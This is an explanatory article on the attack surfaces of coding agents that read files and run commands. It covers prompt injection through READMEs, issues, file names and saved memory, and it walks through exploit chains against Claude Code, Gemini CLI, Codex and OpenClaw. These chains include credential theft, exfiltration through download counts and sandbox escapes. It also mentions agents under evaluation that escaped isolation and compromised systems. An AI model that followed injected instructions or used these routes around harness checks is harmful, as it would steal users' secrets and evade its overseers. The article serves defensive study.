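# Attack surfaces of AI agents that can read files and run commands

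## What is an AI agent with file and command access, and where can it be attacked?

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop, using tools to read files, write files and run commands until it has finished a software task. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI are well-known examples. The model itself can only take in and produce text, so an ordinary program around it, called the harness, carries out the actions it requests. The harness also builds the model's input and enforces whatever permissions apply.

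Agents of this sort now draft a large share of new software. In September 2026, agents drafted more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, up from 17% in March. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, which the project's maintainers can accept or reject. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) takes these figures from GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026). They measure pull requests, not lines of code, and the true share is probably higher because GitHub can count only the agents it detects. The figures also combine agents on developers' own laptops with agents on rented machines in the cloud, and an attacker can reach different things through each. Use of both kinds is growing. *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), in the Japanese trade publication @IT, reports that 55% of the monthly users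 of GitHub's assistant Copilot now use its agent features, up from 35% a year earlier, and that use of the cloud version is growing faster than use of the chat version.

### One task, from request to fix

Suppose a developer clones a repository (downloads a project's files and their history) and finds that one of its tests fails. She starts an agent in the project's folder and asks it in one sentence to find the cause and fix it.

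The harness assembles the model's first input from the vendor's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the developer's one-sentence request and, often, a repository file that tells agents how to work on the project. If the project belongs to someone else, a stranger may have written that file. All the text the model receives at one step is called its context window.

The model's reply is a tool call, a structured request that the harness turns into an action. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, compared six major products and found that all of them have both built-in tools and a shell tool. The built-in tools run in the harness's own code and do common jobs such as reading, editing and searching files. The shell tool accepts any command the developer could type at a terminal and passes it to the operating system.

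To see the failure, the model will probably request the shell tool with the project's test command. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the context window, and the model produces its next request from this longer text. It may open the test file, then the function under test, then the documentation of a library that the function uses. It edits a line and runs the tests again. This cycle of requests and results is called the agent loop. A small bug might take a dozen turns, and long sessions run to hundreds.

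Running a test suite executes the code being tested and every library the project loads. The command line shows little of what those programs do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a routine build command in a project with a malicious dependency (a library from an outside author). The library's build script reads the developer's SSH key, a file that lets her log in to other machines, and alters her shell configuration. The developer sees a harmless-looking build command, and the model receives only what the command prints.

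### Whose rights the agent has

All this happens with the developer's privileges. Like any program she starts, the agent and the commands it runs can normally open every file that she can. Those files include her personal documents and the keys to her employer's servers, which have nothing to do with the failing test.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Among the reports with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved harm to system files, personal files or secrets outside the project. People chose to post these cases, so the percentage doesn't measure how often agents misbehave. Most of the reports involved no attacker. Prompt injection, which is text placed where a model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions, was a cause in 21 of the 290 reports, while a wrong action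 by the model was a cause in 130. An attacker would want the same access that lets an agent erase a home directory by mistake.

Harnesses limit this in two main ways. An approval prompt is a request for a person's consent before an action goes ahead. A sandbox is an enforced limit on the files, processes and network connections a program can reach, so a command that exceeds it fails even when no one is watching.

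The example task would go differently across products. In the comparison by Zhong and colleagues, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot asked before a built-in tool changed a file in the project, while Codex CLI, OpenCode and Cursor made the change without asking. Codex CLI and Cursor ran shell commands in a sandbox by default, but could offer to rerun a failed command outside it. OpenCode had no sandbox, and the other three had one that the user had to turn on. Vendors often change these defaults, so some may be different now.

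The harness can have bugs of its own. When someone finds a security flaw in it, the vendor usually publishes a notice called an advisory, and the flaw receives a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Only 11 of the 290 reports came from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's database of CVEs, while 205 came from issues that people filed on GitHub. That split partly reflects where the researchers looked, but it also suggests that many problems with agents never reach the records that security teams usually consult.

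### Trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. Fixing the failing test crosses several. Text from a stranger's repository enters the context window, the model's output becomes a command, the command reads or changes the developer's files, and the finished fix goes to other people's machines.

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, singles out the points where data enters and leaves the model. It treats outside content entering the context window as hostile and the model as an untrusted code generator, whose output needs checking before anything runs it. In the survey's example, which is similar to the one here, a user asks a coding assistant to find a popular project and set it up. The agent clones a project whose README file contains a sentence addressed to AI systems, and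 ends up downloading and running an attacker's program.

*SoK* nonetheless includes the model's weights in the trusted computing base, the components whose compromise would undermine the whole system's security. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, leaves the model out and calls for systems that stay secure even when the model is hostile, whether because of an attacker's text, an ordinary error or a bad objective. On this view, security should be enforced at the action boundary, where the model's requests turn into file access, commands, network traffic or changes to stored state. The paper cites an incident in which agents that OpenAI was evaluating internally, with the model's safeguards reduced, got past their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI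 and at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

Some of this disagreement is about whether to describe agents as they are or say how they should be built. If a harness runs every shell command without approval or a sandbox, the model is in practice part of the trusted base, because nothing else can block a harmful command. As a design goal, the stricter position of keeping the model out of the trusted base seems better, because nobody can yet certify from a model's weights how it will respond to every text it might read in a repository.

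### How an agent differs from a conventional program

In conventional software, a programmer settles most of the workflow in advance. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's workflow instead takes shape while it runs, because the model's output determines which actions the harness takes, and that output depends on the task and on whatever the agent has read so far.

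An attacker who wants to use input data to make a conventional test runner delete a file generally needs a bug that lets data act as instructions. An attacker may not need such a bug against an agent, because an agent turns text into actions by design. A line of test output that reports a wrong date should change what the model requests next, but a hostile sentence on the following line may change it too.

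Web browsers also routinely run strangers' scripts, but a browser usually has an explicit address for each script and firm mechanisms for confining it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* finds that in current agents, an instruction's origin is hard to establish once it is in the context window, and the means of limiting its authority are missing or unreliable.

The user's role also differs, because she delegates the task without choosing each file and command. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and the phone's owner can agree to them at installation. Nobody can write such a list for "fix the failing test", which may require changing one line in the project, downloading a newer version of a library, or reading a settings file in the home directory. Whoever sets the agent's permissions must guess, and permissions that are too narrow block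 legitimate work.

Kim and colleagues describe agents along seven dimensions of flexibility, including the sources an agent reads, who defines its workflow and what actions it can take. They argue that more flexibility generally means a broader attack surface. A coding agent with a shell is near the flexible end of most of these dimensions. Their argument is based on how agents are structured, not on measurements, but the example of the failing test supports it. Network access and the shell are the obvious things to remove for safety, but the agent cannot run the test without the shell.

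### The attack surface of the example task

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines an *attack surface* as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, written long before there were coding agents, Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed counting a system's opportunities for attack instead of its bugs, and they tried the idea on versions of Windows.

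Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, made the idea formal. They write the surface as a triple, ⟨M, C, I⟩:

- M is the set of entry points and exit points. These are the methods, or callable pieces of the program, that receive data from the system's surroundings or send data to them.
- C is the set of channels through which an attacker connects, such as network sockets.
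- I is the set of untrusted data items. These are stored things, such as files and database records, that both the attacker and the system can reach, so that the attacker can write today what the system reads tomorrow.

An attacker who takes over a method gains that method's privilege, so Manadhata and colleagues weight the parts of the attack surface rather than just count them. They state that the result does not describe the quality of the code. A system with a large attack surface may have few vulnerabilities.

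Much of the example fits this scheme. The file-reading tool and the code that returns test output are entry points, and the file-editing tool is an exit point. The connections to the model's provider and to the sites that distribute libraries are channels. The cloned repository is one large untrusted data item.

Manadhata and colleagues found the direct entry points of mail and file-transfer servers by searching the source code for methods that call particular input functions. This approach fits the shell tool less well. The same search of a harness's source code would list the shell tool as one method among many, even though the model can use it to start any program that the developer's account can run.

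Their concept of an indirect entry point, a method that receives outside data through another method, is more useful here. They had no tool that could trace these entry points automatically, even in the conventional servers they studied. Nearly every tool in an agent is an indirect entry point, because the model produces each request from a single context window that can contain everything the agent has read in the session. A line in a README can therefore affect a shell command or a file edit, even though no programmer connected the two.

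*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which an instruction hidden in a code file led Claude Code to read secret keys from a settings file and send them to an attacker's server using a network diagnostic command. The harness required approval for many commands that can contact unknown addresses, but it allowed this one without asking. The paper examines eleven real attacks on agents and finds that each violated at least two security principles, one of which was always control over where information flows.

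Credentials are more a target than an entry point, since the attacker seldom needs to alter them. They still belong on the list because a stolen key gives access to other systems. This enlarges the blast radius, which is everything an attacker could read, change or destroy after taking control of the agent. The code that the agent writes is a delayed exit point. If the developer shares her fix in a pull request, it may later run on the computers of people who never used an agent.

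| Surface | In the failing-test task | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Text read | Source files, test output, the project's instruction file, library documentation | Influence over the model's next requests |
| Harness code | The code that interprets tool calls, applies command rules and starts the sandbox | Actions that skip approval or escape the sandbox |
| Add-ons | Skills, plugins and tool servers, which give the agent new instructions, code or tools | A lasting place inside the agent, often with the user's rights |
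| Credentials | SSH keys, access tokens and passwords that the developer's account can read | Entry to other systems, even after the session ends |
| Network | Connections to the model's provider, library sites and web pages | A way in for hostile text and code, and a way out for secrets |
| Code produced | The edited files, any new dependency and the pull request | Flaws or back doors on other people's machines |

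## How can text that an agent reads change what it does?

A language model receives instructions and other text in the same form. In the failing-test example, the developer's request and the README are in the same context window. Software splits all of this text into tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and the model predicts the next token. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that this is the root of the problem, because nothing inside the model marks one token as an instruction and another as data.

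The title refers to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent it with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the form's contents so the database can never run the contents as a command. Models have no equivalent. A harness can put tags around outside content, and a vendor can train the model to give tagged text less weight, but the tags are tokens too, and their effect depends on what the model has learned. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that persistent attackers have consistently got past such markings, and conjectures that the same will be true of any defence that relies on the model to tell instructions from data.

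### From a sentence in a file to a command

*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack from start to finish. The attacker first puts a sentence into something agents read, such as a file of coding rules that developers share online. The sentence needs no code or alarming words. If it describes a routine chore to do before the main work, it looks like the many real requirements in a project's files.

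Later, a developer who doesn't know of the attacker asks for an ordinary change. The harness loads the file, and the model's next tool call may follow the planted sentence as well as, or instead of, the developer's request. If the harness's rules allow the call, the harness runs it with the developer's permissions.

Once an agent accepts a planted instruction, it works on the attacker's task as it would on any other. Liu and colleagues tried 314 planted instructions on 2025 versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot and recorded the commands the assistants ran. When one instruction asked for cloud credentials, the assistant started searching the whole disk, then narrowed the search to the home directory. An attacker can name a goal and let the model work out the details, whereas conventional malware often fails on a machine its author didn't anticipate.

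Later models are still vulnerable to this kind of attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* describes a July 2026 demonstration by Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, that worked against Claude Code with Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and against Codex with GPT-5.5. The user asked for a security review of an open-source library whose documentation presented one of its scripts as a normal part of such a review. Both agents ran the script, which started a malicious program. They were in a mode in which the product approves commands it classes as low-risk without asking anyone, so the attacker's documentation influenced both the model's plan and the check on that plan.

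An attacker may be able to change what an agent does with false data alone, without giving it an instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that such data can corrupt the details of a tool call even when the model is following only its user. If a README gives the name of an attacker's library in place of the required one, an agent that relies on it may install the attacker's library while doing exactly what the developer asked.

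### The confused deputy

Security engineers called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to files there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the right permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

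Hardy could find no faulty line in the compiler, because the code that wrote debugging output had been correct until the staff gave the compiler its extra permission. He concluded that the compiler held authority from both the company and the user, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a particular write. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing authority it legitimately holds. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. With capabilities, a user could direct debugging output only to a file he was entitled to write.

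A coding agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It runs with the developer's permissions, but strangers write some of the text that determines how it uses them. A command that reads her SSH key runs with her permissions whether her request or a sentence in a README led to it, and the operating system cannot distinguish the two cases.

Hardy's compiler took the file name through one known input, so a programmer could find where the compiler combined the two authorities. In an agent, the model combines them at every step. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. On this account, a designer can repair a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks on a model.

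### Who can write what an agent reads

An attacker has to get text into the agent's context window, and a software project has many places to put it. These places differ mainly in who has permission to write to them.

A project's maintainers control its documentation, including the instruction files meant for agents, and outsiders can propose changes to it. When an agent works in a stranger's repository, the stranger controls all of this text. People and agents may also see different text in the same file. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists a CVE in the coding agent Roo-Code that involves instructions in a README's HTML comments. A web page doesn't normally display such comments, but an agent that opens the file reads them.

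Code comments come from whoever wrote the code, which for most projects includes the people who wrote every library the project uses. The developer could name few of them. File names can also carry instructions to an agent. Liu and colleagues cite a flaw in the coding assistant Windsurf, which added file names to the model's input, so an instruction in a file name could lead the agent to leak data.

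Issues are the most open way to put text in front of an agent. An issue is a public bug report or feature request, and on most public GitHub repositories anyone with a free account can open one, comment on it or submit a pull request. Daniel Vaughan's *IssueTrojanBench* (2026), a summary of a benchmark from Concordia University, notes that an agent asked to fix an issue may read its comments, linked PDFs and linked websites along with the source code. The person who opened an issue can also edit it without any special rights, and the security site Cybersensus describes an attack in which someone edits the issue after it has triggered an automated job but before the agent reads it.

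Text on a web page can come from the site's owner and, where the site allows it, from anyone who posts a comment or review. Liu and colleagues report that hidden instructions on a page could lead the assistant in versions of Cursor before 2.0 to run commands without approval.

Much of the text in command output comes from people, even though it looks machine-generated. A test runner prints messages that the test's author wrote, and an error message may include text from a data file that came from somewhere else. Replies from tool servers can also contain other people's text. If a server fetches messages from a public chat channel, anyone who can post in the channel can write to the agent's context window.

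Saved memory consists of notes that an agent keeps for later sessions. In principle, only the user and the agent write these notes, but the agent bases them on what it has read, so anyone whose text it reads may end up adding to them too.

### One public issue and three coding agents

Many projects now run agents unattended. GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, can start a job whenever someone opens an issue, and the job can pass the issue to an agent to sort, answer or compare with earlier reports. The agent then reads a stranger's text while running on a machine that often holds an access token for the repository and a key for the model provider's service.

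Elad Meged, a researcher at the security company Novee, attacked the automated workflows in the vendors' own public repositories for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. He presented the full results at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a single malicious GitHub issue was enough to start the attacks. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) points out that the vendors could not blame careless users for the failures, because the workflows ran in default configurations.

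Meged found three flaws in Claude Code, each after Anthropic had patched the previous one. The harness put commands through 23 security checks, but the checks treated one option as harmless text, while the program that ran the command treated it as the location of something to run. This let Meged run his own code on the machine, read its files and take the GitHub and Anthropic credentials.

Anthropic then removed the agent's access to the shell. Meged got secrets out again through commands that the harness approved automatically because they only read files. In the last round, he used public download counts on Hugging Face. The agent could request files from a repository that the attacker controlled, and Hugging Face counted each request as a download. The pattern of counts could encode a secret. Anthropic paid bounties for the findings and published the last one as a CVE. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316*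 (2026), the official record, gives the version that fixed it, and its June 2026 assessment lists no known exploitation.

Google's Gemini CLI workflow used the security settings that Google's documentation recommended for untrusted input. The workflow limited which commands the agent could run and removed secrets from the environment of each process the agent started. But the harness failed to enforce a configured restriction when it ran the command, and the new process could still read its parent process's secrets. With the stolen token, an attacker might have been able to change Gemini CLI's own repository and, through it, the software that other organisations install.

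Google had already published an advisory in April. The copy in OSV, an open vulnerability database, *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), lists the maximum CVSS score of 10.0 for an attack that requires no account privileges or user action. Google changed how the product decides what to trust when it runs unattended, even though this broke existing set-ups. By September, Google had deprecated the product, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), which covers a separate flaw in plugins.

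An OpenAI workflow used Codex to look for duplicate issues in two passes that shared a folder. During the first pass, text in an attacker's issue could lead the agent to write to AGENTS.md, a file that Codex reads for instructions. The second pass had more privileges and loaded the file as trusted guidance. The sandbox made some files read-only, but Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026) attributes the flaw to a mistake in the rule that selected them. OpenAI split the workflow into isolated jobs and documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. Underhill reports the researchers' warning that other organisations with multi-pass workflows may still be vulnerable.

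In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Meged says that prompt injection was "just the delivery mechanism" and that the vulnerabilities were in the harness's decisions about trust. One component labelled a command or file safe, and a later component relied on that label in a setting where the command or file was no longer safe. For example, a command that only reads a file is harmless on a laptop but leaks the file if the workflow posts the output on a public page.

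The diagnosis fits all three products, though it also reflects which parts of them Meged examined. Each attack chain depended on the model acting on an issue written by a stranger, and none of the reported fixes changed that behavior.

Other researchers had found the same weakness independently. Aikido, a security company, had earlier shown that attackers could use text from issues to take over GitHub workflows that used any of these agents. Microsoft (2026) reported in June that Claude Code's GitHub Action could expose a workflow's secrets when it processed untrusted content. GMO Flatt Security found that one mode of the same Action did not check whether a human account had triggered the job.

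At least one real attack has occurred. Cybersensus reports that in February 2026 attackers put a prompt injection in the title of an issue for Cline, another coding agent, whose maintainers used Claude Code to sort issues. The attackers stole a publishing token and released an unauthorised version of a package. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee found configurations like the vendors' in more than 100 public repositories.

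### Injections that outlast a session

A context window lasts only as long as its session, so a planted sentence disappears when the session ends unless the agent has written down something that it will read in a later session.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes SpAIware, an attack that used the memory feature of ChatGPT's Mac app. A hostile document or website led the app to save the attacker's instructions among the user's stored preferences. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by putting the text in the address of an invisible image. The leak continued even if the user closed the original document and started a new conversation. The attack worked because the app treated its memory as a record of the user's wishes, even though a stranger's text could write to it.

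Coding agents have similar stores. Adversa AI's *Claude Code Agent Security Risks* lists two for Claude Code: CLAUDE.md project files, which give it instructions, and a memory that it loads at startup. The Codex case has the same structure as SpAIware on a smaller scale, since the first pass left a file containing instructions that the second pass followed.

An injection can also make a lasting change to an agent's permissions. Liu and colleagues describe a flaw in GitHub Copilot in which text hidden in a source file could lead the assistant to edit the code editor's settings so that later terminal commands ran without approval.

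Injected text may spread further through files in a repository than through any of these. If an agent adds a hostile line to a project's instruction file and a maintainer accepts the change, every colleague's agent will read it, and the line will stay in the project's history under a trusted name. None of the cases above got that far, but the Codex workflow shows the step this depends on: an agent's own output comes back as trusted input. Someone cleaning up after an injection therefore has to check everything the agent could have written, because ending the session removes only the copy in the context window.

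### A flaw to fix, or a lasting property of models?

People disagree about whether prompt injection counts as a vulnerability in a product, and the public record supports both answers. Lv and colleagues built an automated auditor called AgentLens and ran it on five popular open-source coding agents. AgentLens searches an agent's code for ways that text from an outsider could reach sensitive operations, such as running a command, then tries each one on the running agent. They confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, 12 of which now have CVEs. Seven of those 12 involve hostile text in a README, a project's coding standard, a code comment or a tool server's reply.

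Some of these CVE entries look odd beside conventional ones. In two of them, for the agents Aider and MetaGPT, an attacker supplied a coding standard, and the agent followed it and wrote database code that was open to SQL injection. A human programmer who followed the same standard would produce the same code, but nobody would file a CVE against the programmer's text editor. The argument for filing one against an agent is that its makers chose to let a project file override safe practice and could add a check on the code the agent writes.

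The paper classifies two of the flaws in Roo-Code as violations of the separation between outside content and trusted instructions. If David C is right, no product built on a current model can guarantee that separation, so a similar entry would fit almost any coding agent. A CVE shows that someone reported a problem and that an organisation authorised to issue CVE numbers accepted it, but not that the vendor agreed or that a complete fix exists.

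Vendors have mostly treated prompt injection as a precondition for the attack and looked for the flaw elsewhere. Anthropic's advisory on the download counts, which GitLab reproduces, describes a hidden channel for data and says an attacker first had to get untrusted content into the context window. The title of Google's advisory refers to bypasses of workspace trust and the list of permitted tools. OpenAI chose to document AGENTS.md as untrusted input, which leaves part of the defense to whoever sets up the workflow.

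Vendors also disagree about how far a user's consent relieves them of responsibility for an attack. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers* covers GhostApproval, a flaw that the security company Wiz reported to the makers of six coding assistants. A hostile repository could contain a link that looked like a harmless project file but led to a sensitive file elsewhere on the machine. Amazon, Cursor and Google rated the flaw high or critical and fixed it. Anthropic rejected the report because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit, although the approval prompt had named only the harmless-looking file. Later versions of Claude Code do resolve the link to its real target.

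Treating each injection route as a product flaw helps users, who get a version number to check, and the vendor, which gets something definite to repair. Meged says that Anthropic's patches closed the holes he reported, but that he could also see from each patch where to look next. He complains that paying a bounty for each bypass let the company regard the matter as closed while the underlying exposure remained.

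Liu and colleagues call the root cause architectural, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes a similar view, though it says defences inside the model can substantially reduce the number of successful attacks. How much that reduction helps depends on what each attempt costs the attacker. Opening another GitHub issue is free, so an attacker who fails with one wording can try many more.

Perfectly separating instructions from data would also create a problem, because agents need to follow some of the instructions they find. The README in the failing-test example may explain how to run the tests, and an agent that ignored it could not do the job. The model has to judge which of a file's instructions to follow, even though the ones it should follow and the ones it should ignore may have the same author and tone.

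On present evidence, current models will remain susceptible to injection, but vendors can often fix the flaws that let a particular injection do damage. Changing what the agent is authorized to do is therefore the more promising approach. David C recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's, a rule that came out of an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under that rule, an agent that had read a stranger's README could no longer open the developer's SSH key, whatever the README contained.

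## What goes wrong in the software around the model?

Lowering an agent's privileges when it reads a stranger's text works only if a program enforces the lower limit. In most agents that program is the harness, which has bugs like any other software. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* that these bugs can undo precautions that work well on their own. For example, the code that reads the model's reply may discard its refusal of a dangerous request, or the harness may open a file outside the sandbox.

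Programmers have known about most of these bugs for decades. They are more dangerous in a harness because every part of it runs with the user's full rights, so nothing inside the harness stops a fault in one part from affecting the others.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore argues that the enforcing software must safely handle any request the model might make, just as an operating system's kernel must safely handle any request from a hostile program.

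Much of the public evidence on how far harnesses fall short of this standard is about OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that appeared in November 2025. It runs on the user's machine, takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and can run commands, handle files and operate a web browser. It does more than a coding agent but has the same main parts.

### Five places where a check can be missing

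Zhang and colleagues diagrammed how data moves through OpenClaw and identified five trust boundaries. They applied STRIDE, a standard list of threat types, at each one. The harness should run a yes-or-no check at every boundary before it lets the data through.

Software that adds text to a prompt can put unsafe text among trusted instructions. OpenClaw used to insert the name of the user's working folder into the model's standing instructions. Folder names can contain line breaks and invisible characters, so whoever named the folder could add what looked like another instruction. This is prompt injection, but it has a specific cause in the code, and a programmer can fix it by removing those characters before inserting the name.

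The second boundary lies between an argument and its execution. A harness assembles commands and scripts from pieces that a model or a user supplies, and it must keep data from being run as a command. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes advisories in which OpenClaw failed to do this because it copied unchecked text into the files that tell the operating system which background tasks to start. SQL injection works in much the same way.

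The software around a model should limit even a well-formed action to the resources meant for it. OpenClaw could run an agent's tools inside Docker, a program that isolates other programs in containers, but it passed the container's settings to Docker without checking them. A malicious plugin or an altered settings file could therefore request a container with access to the host machine's controls. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that the isolation had come entirely from Docker's defaults. The fix was almost all new code, with 691 lines added and six removed.

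Before the harness sends data over the network, it needs to check whether the destination should receive it. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2026-25253, in the web page from which users control OpenClaw. The page read a server address from the link the user had clicked and sent her access token to that server. An attacker with the token could turn off approval prompts and make commands run outside the sandbox. Mav Levin, who found the flaw, said that those defences exist to contain a misbehaving model and that users might wrongly expect them to stop this attack too.

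The last boundary is between a caller and the code that handles the call, where the harness must check that the caller is allowed to give the order. OpenClaw users can list the people allowed to message their agent. For the chat service Nextcloud Talk, OpenClaw accepted a message if either the sender's permanent ID or their display name matched an entry on the list. Because users can change their display names, a stranger could rename himself "alice" and, if Alice was on the list, give the agent orders as if he were her.

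Suwansathit and colleagues found the same mistake in at least 13 advisories, covering Telegram, Discord, Google Chat and other services. The Telegram code had an automated test to confirm that matching by username worked, and since the fix the same test confirms that such matching fails. The programmers had intended to match by username, so testing the program against their intentions could not have exposed the flaw.

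Neither the renamed stranger nor the hostile link needs to deceive the model. Training a model to resist injection would do nothing about either.

### The OpenClaw advisories

Suwansathit and colleagues classified 470 advisories about OpenClaw that came in three waves between 31 January and 15 April 2026. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 by 16 February. Another 150 followed between 17 and 28 February, while developers were still merging fixes for the first wave, and 247 more arrived from March to mid-April.

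| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connects the other parts and checks who is calling | 121 | 25.7% |
| Messaging channels | Receive and send messages through chat apps | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | Decides which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | Carries out tool calls, including file and browser operations | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | Confines tools in a Docker sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
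| Plugins and skills | Install and load add-ons | 28 | 6.0% |
| Context window | Holds the text that the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host operating system | Provides the shell, files and network | 3 | 0.6% |
| Model provider connection | Sends prompts and receives replies | 2 | 0.4% |
| Communication between agents | Passes messages from one agent to another | 1 | 0.2% |

The gateway and the messaging channels account for just over half of the flaws. Like any online service, both have to determine who is calling and what the caller may do. The channels had so many flaws partly because OpenClaw supported 15 messaging platforms and the code for each did its own checking, so developers could repeat one mistake many times. Many of the flaws in the command policy came from judging a command by its text. Such filters are often unreliable because the shell may interpret the command differently.

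The context window's 2.3% does not measure the share of attacks that use prompt injection, because attackers can also use injected text to exploit flaws that the table lists under tool dispatch or the gateway.

The shares also depend on where people have looked. In a February snapshot of 190 advisories, the command policy had the largest share, 24.2%, and the gateway had 21.1%. By April the command policy's share had dropped by about a third, even though its count had risen from 46 to 77.

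Zhang and colleagues count 602 advisories for the same project. Both counts start on 31 January, but theirs runs a month longer, to 15 May, so the two figures come from the same growing list at different dates. The number of advisories depends on how hard people have searched as well as how many flaws there are, so it is a limited measure of a product's safety.

### How moderate flaws combine

An advisory's severity rating normally describes one flaw. Suwansathit and colleagues examined three OpenClaw advisories, each rated moderate or high, whose flaws together let an attacker go from a single tool call to running any command on the user's machine.

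Two of the flaws let a caller choose which server OpenClaw connected to. One was in the code for outgoing messages and the other in a tool that the model could use. OpenClaw sent its access token when it connected, so an attacker's server would receive the token. The third flaw let anyone who held the token rewrite the rules on which commands could run without approval. An attacker would need one of the first two flaws to get the token and the third to change the rules with it.

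Each assumption behind these flaws was reasonable if the other parts of the program worked correctly. The connection code relied on its callers to supply a sensible address, and the approval code relied on the token to prove that the caller was a legitimate operator. Suwansathit and colleagues found throughout the advisories that each part of OpenClaw made its own decisions about trust, with no common policy. Patching one part leaves the others relying on similar assumptions. OpenClaw lacked complete mediation, the principle that a system must check every request against its security policy, with no way to bypass the check.

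More combinations appeared after the April count. The Hacker News' *Four OpenClaw Flaws Enable Data Theft, Privilege Escalation, and Persistence* (2026) covers a set that the security company Cyera published in May. An attacker already inside the sandbox, perhaps through a prompt injection or a malicious plugin, could use the flaws to read secrets, gain the owner's powers and leave a back door on the host. The attacker could gain the owner's powers because OpenClaw let callers state for themselves whether they were the owner. The maintainers fixed this by issuing separate tokens to owners and non-owners.

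The Hacker News' *Researcher Details WhatsApp-to-Host Attack Chain Using Three OpenClaw Flaws* (2026) describes three more flaws, which the researcher Chinmohan Nayak reported in July. One was again in the container settings, where the list of forbidden folders did not cover every request that would expose them. According to Nayak, an outsider with no prior access could start the attack with a WhatsApp message. The maintainers had said in their advisories that the practical impact depended on the configuration and on whether less trusted input could reach the faulty code.

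Those two statements are compatible, because a user has much less to fear from these flaws when only she can message her agent than when it is connected to a public channel. The software is the same in both cases, so a single severity score for a flaw can't be right for both.

### Searching the code for these flaws

If harness flaws are ordinary bugs, ordinary tools might find them. Zhang and colleagues tested two, Semgrep and CodeQL, which search source code for risky patterns without running it. They then added 47 rules of their own to Semgrep and 30 to CodeQL to look for missing checks at the five boundaries, and called the result ClawAudit.

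They kept 446 of the 602 advisories, dropping 130 because they couldn't find the change that fixed the flaw and 26 because the affected files contained no code in the languages the tools scanned. They wrote their rules using only the 229 published before 1 April 2026, and tested them once on the 217 published later. The main measure was recall, the share of known flaws that a tool detects.

| Tool | Recall with standard rules | Recall with ClawAudit's rules added |
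|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

These figures are for the later advisories. Recall on the earlier ones was similar, at 65.5% and 79.0% with the added rules, so the rules were not simply fitted to the cases they came from. The standard rules did badly because they were written for conventional websites. With its standard rules, Semgrep found none of the 15 flaws in which a link leads a program to the wrong file. It found 13 with ClawAudit's rules.

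The scoring was generous, however, because a tool got credit for detecting a flaw if it raised a warning anywhere in a file that the fix had changed, even if the warning was about something else. A rule that raises many warnings will score well whether or not it identifies the flaw.

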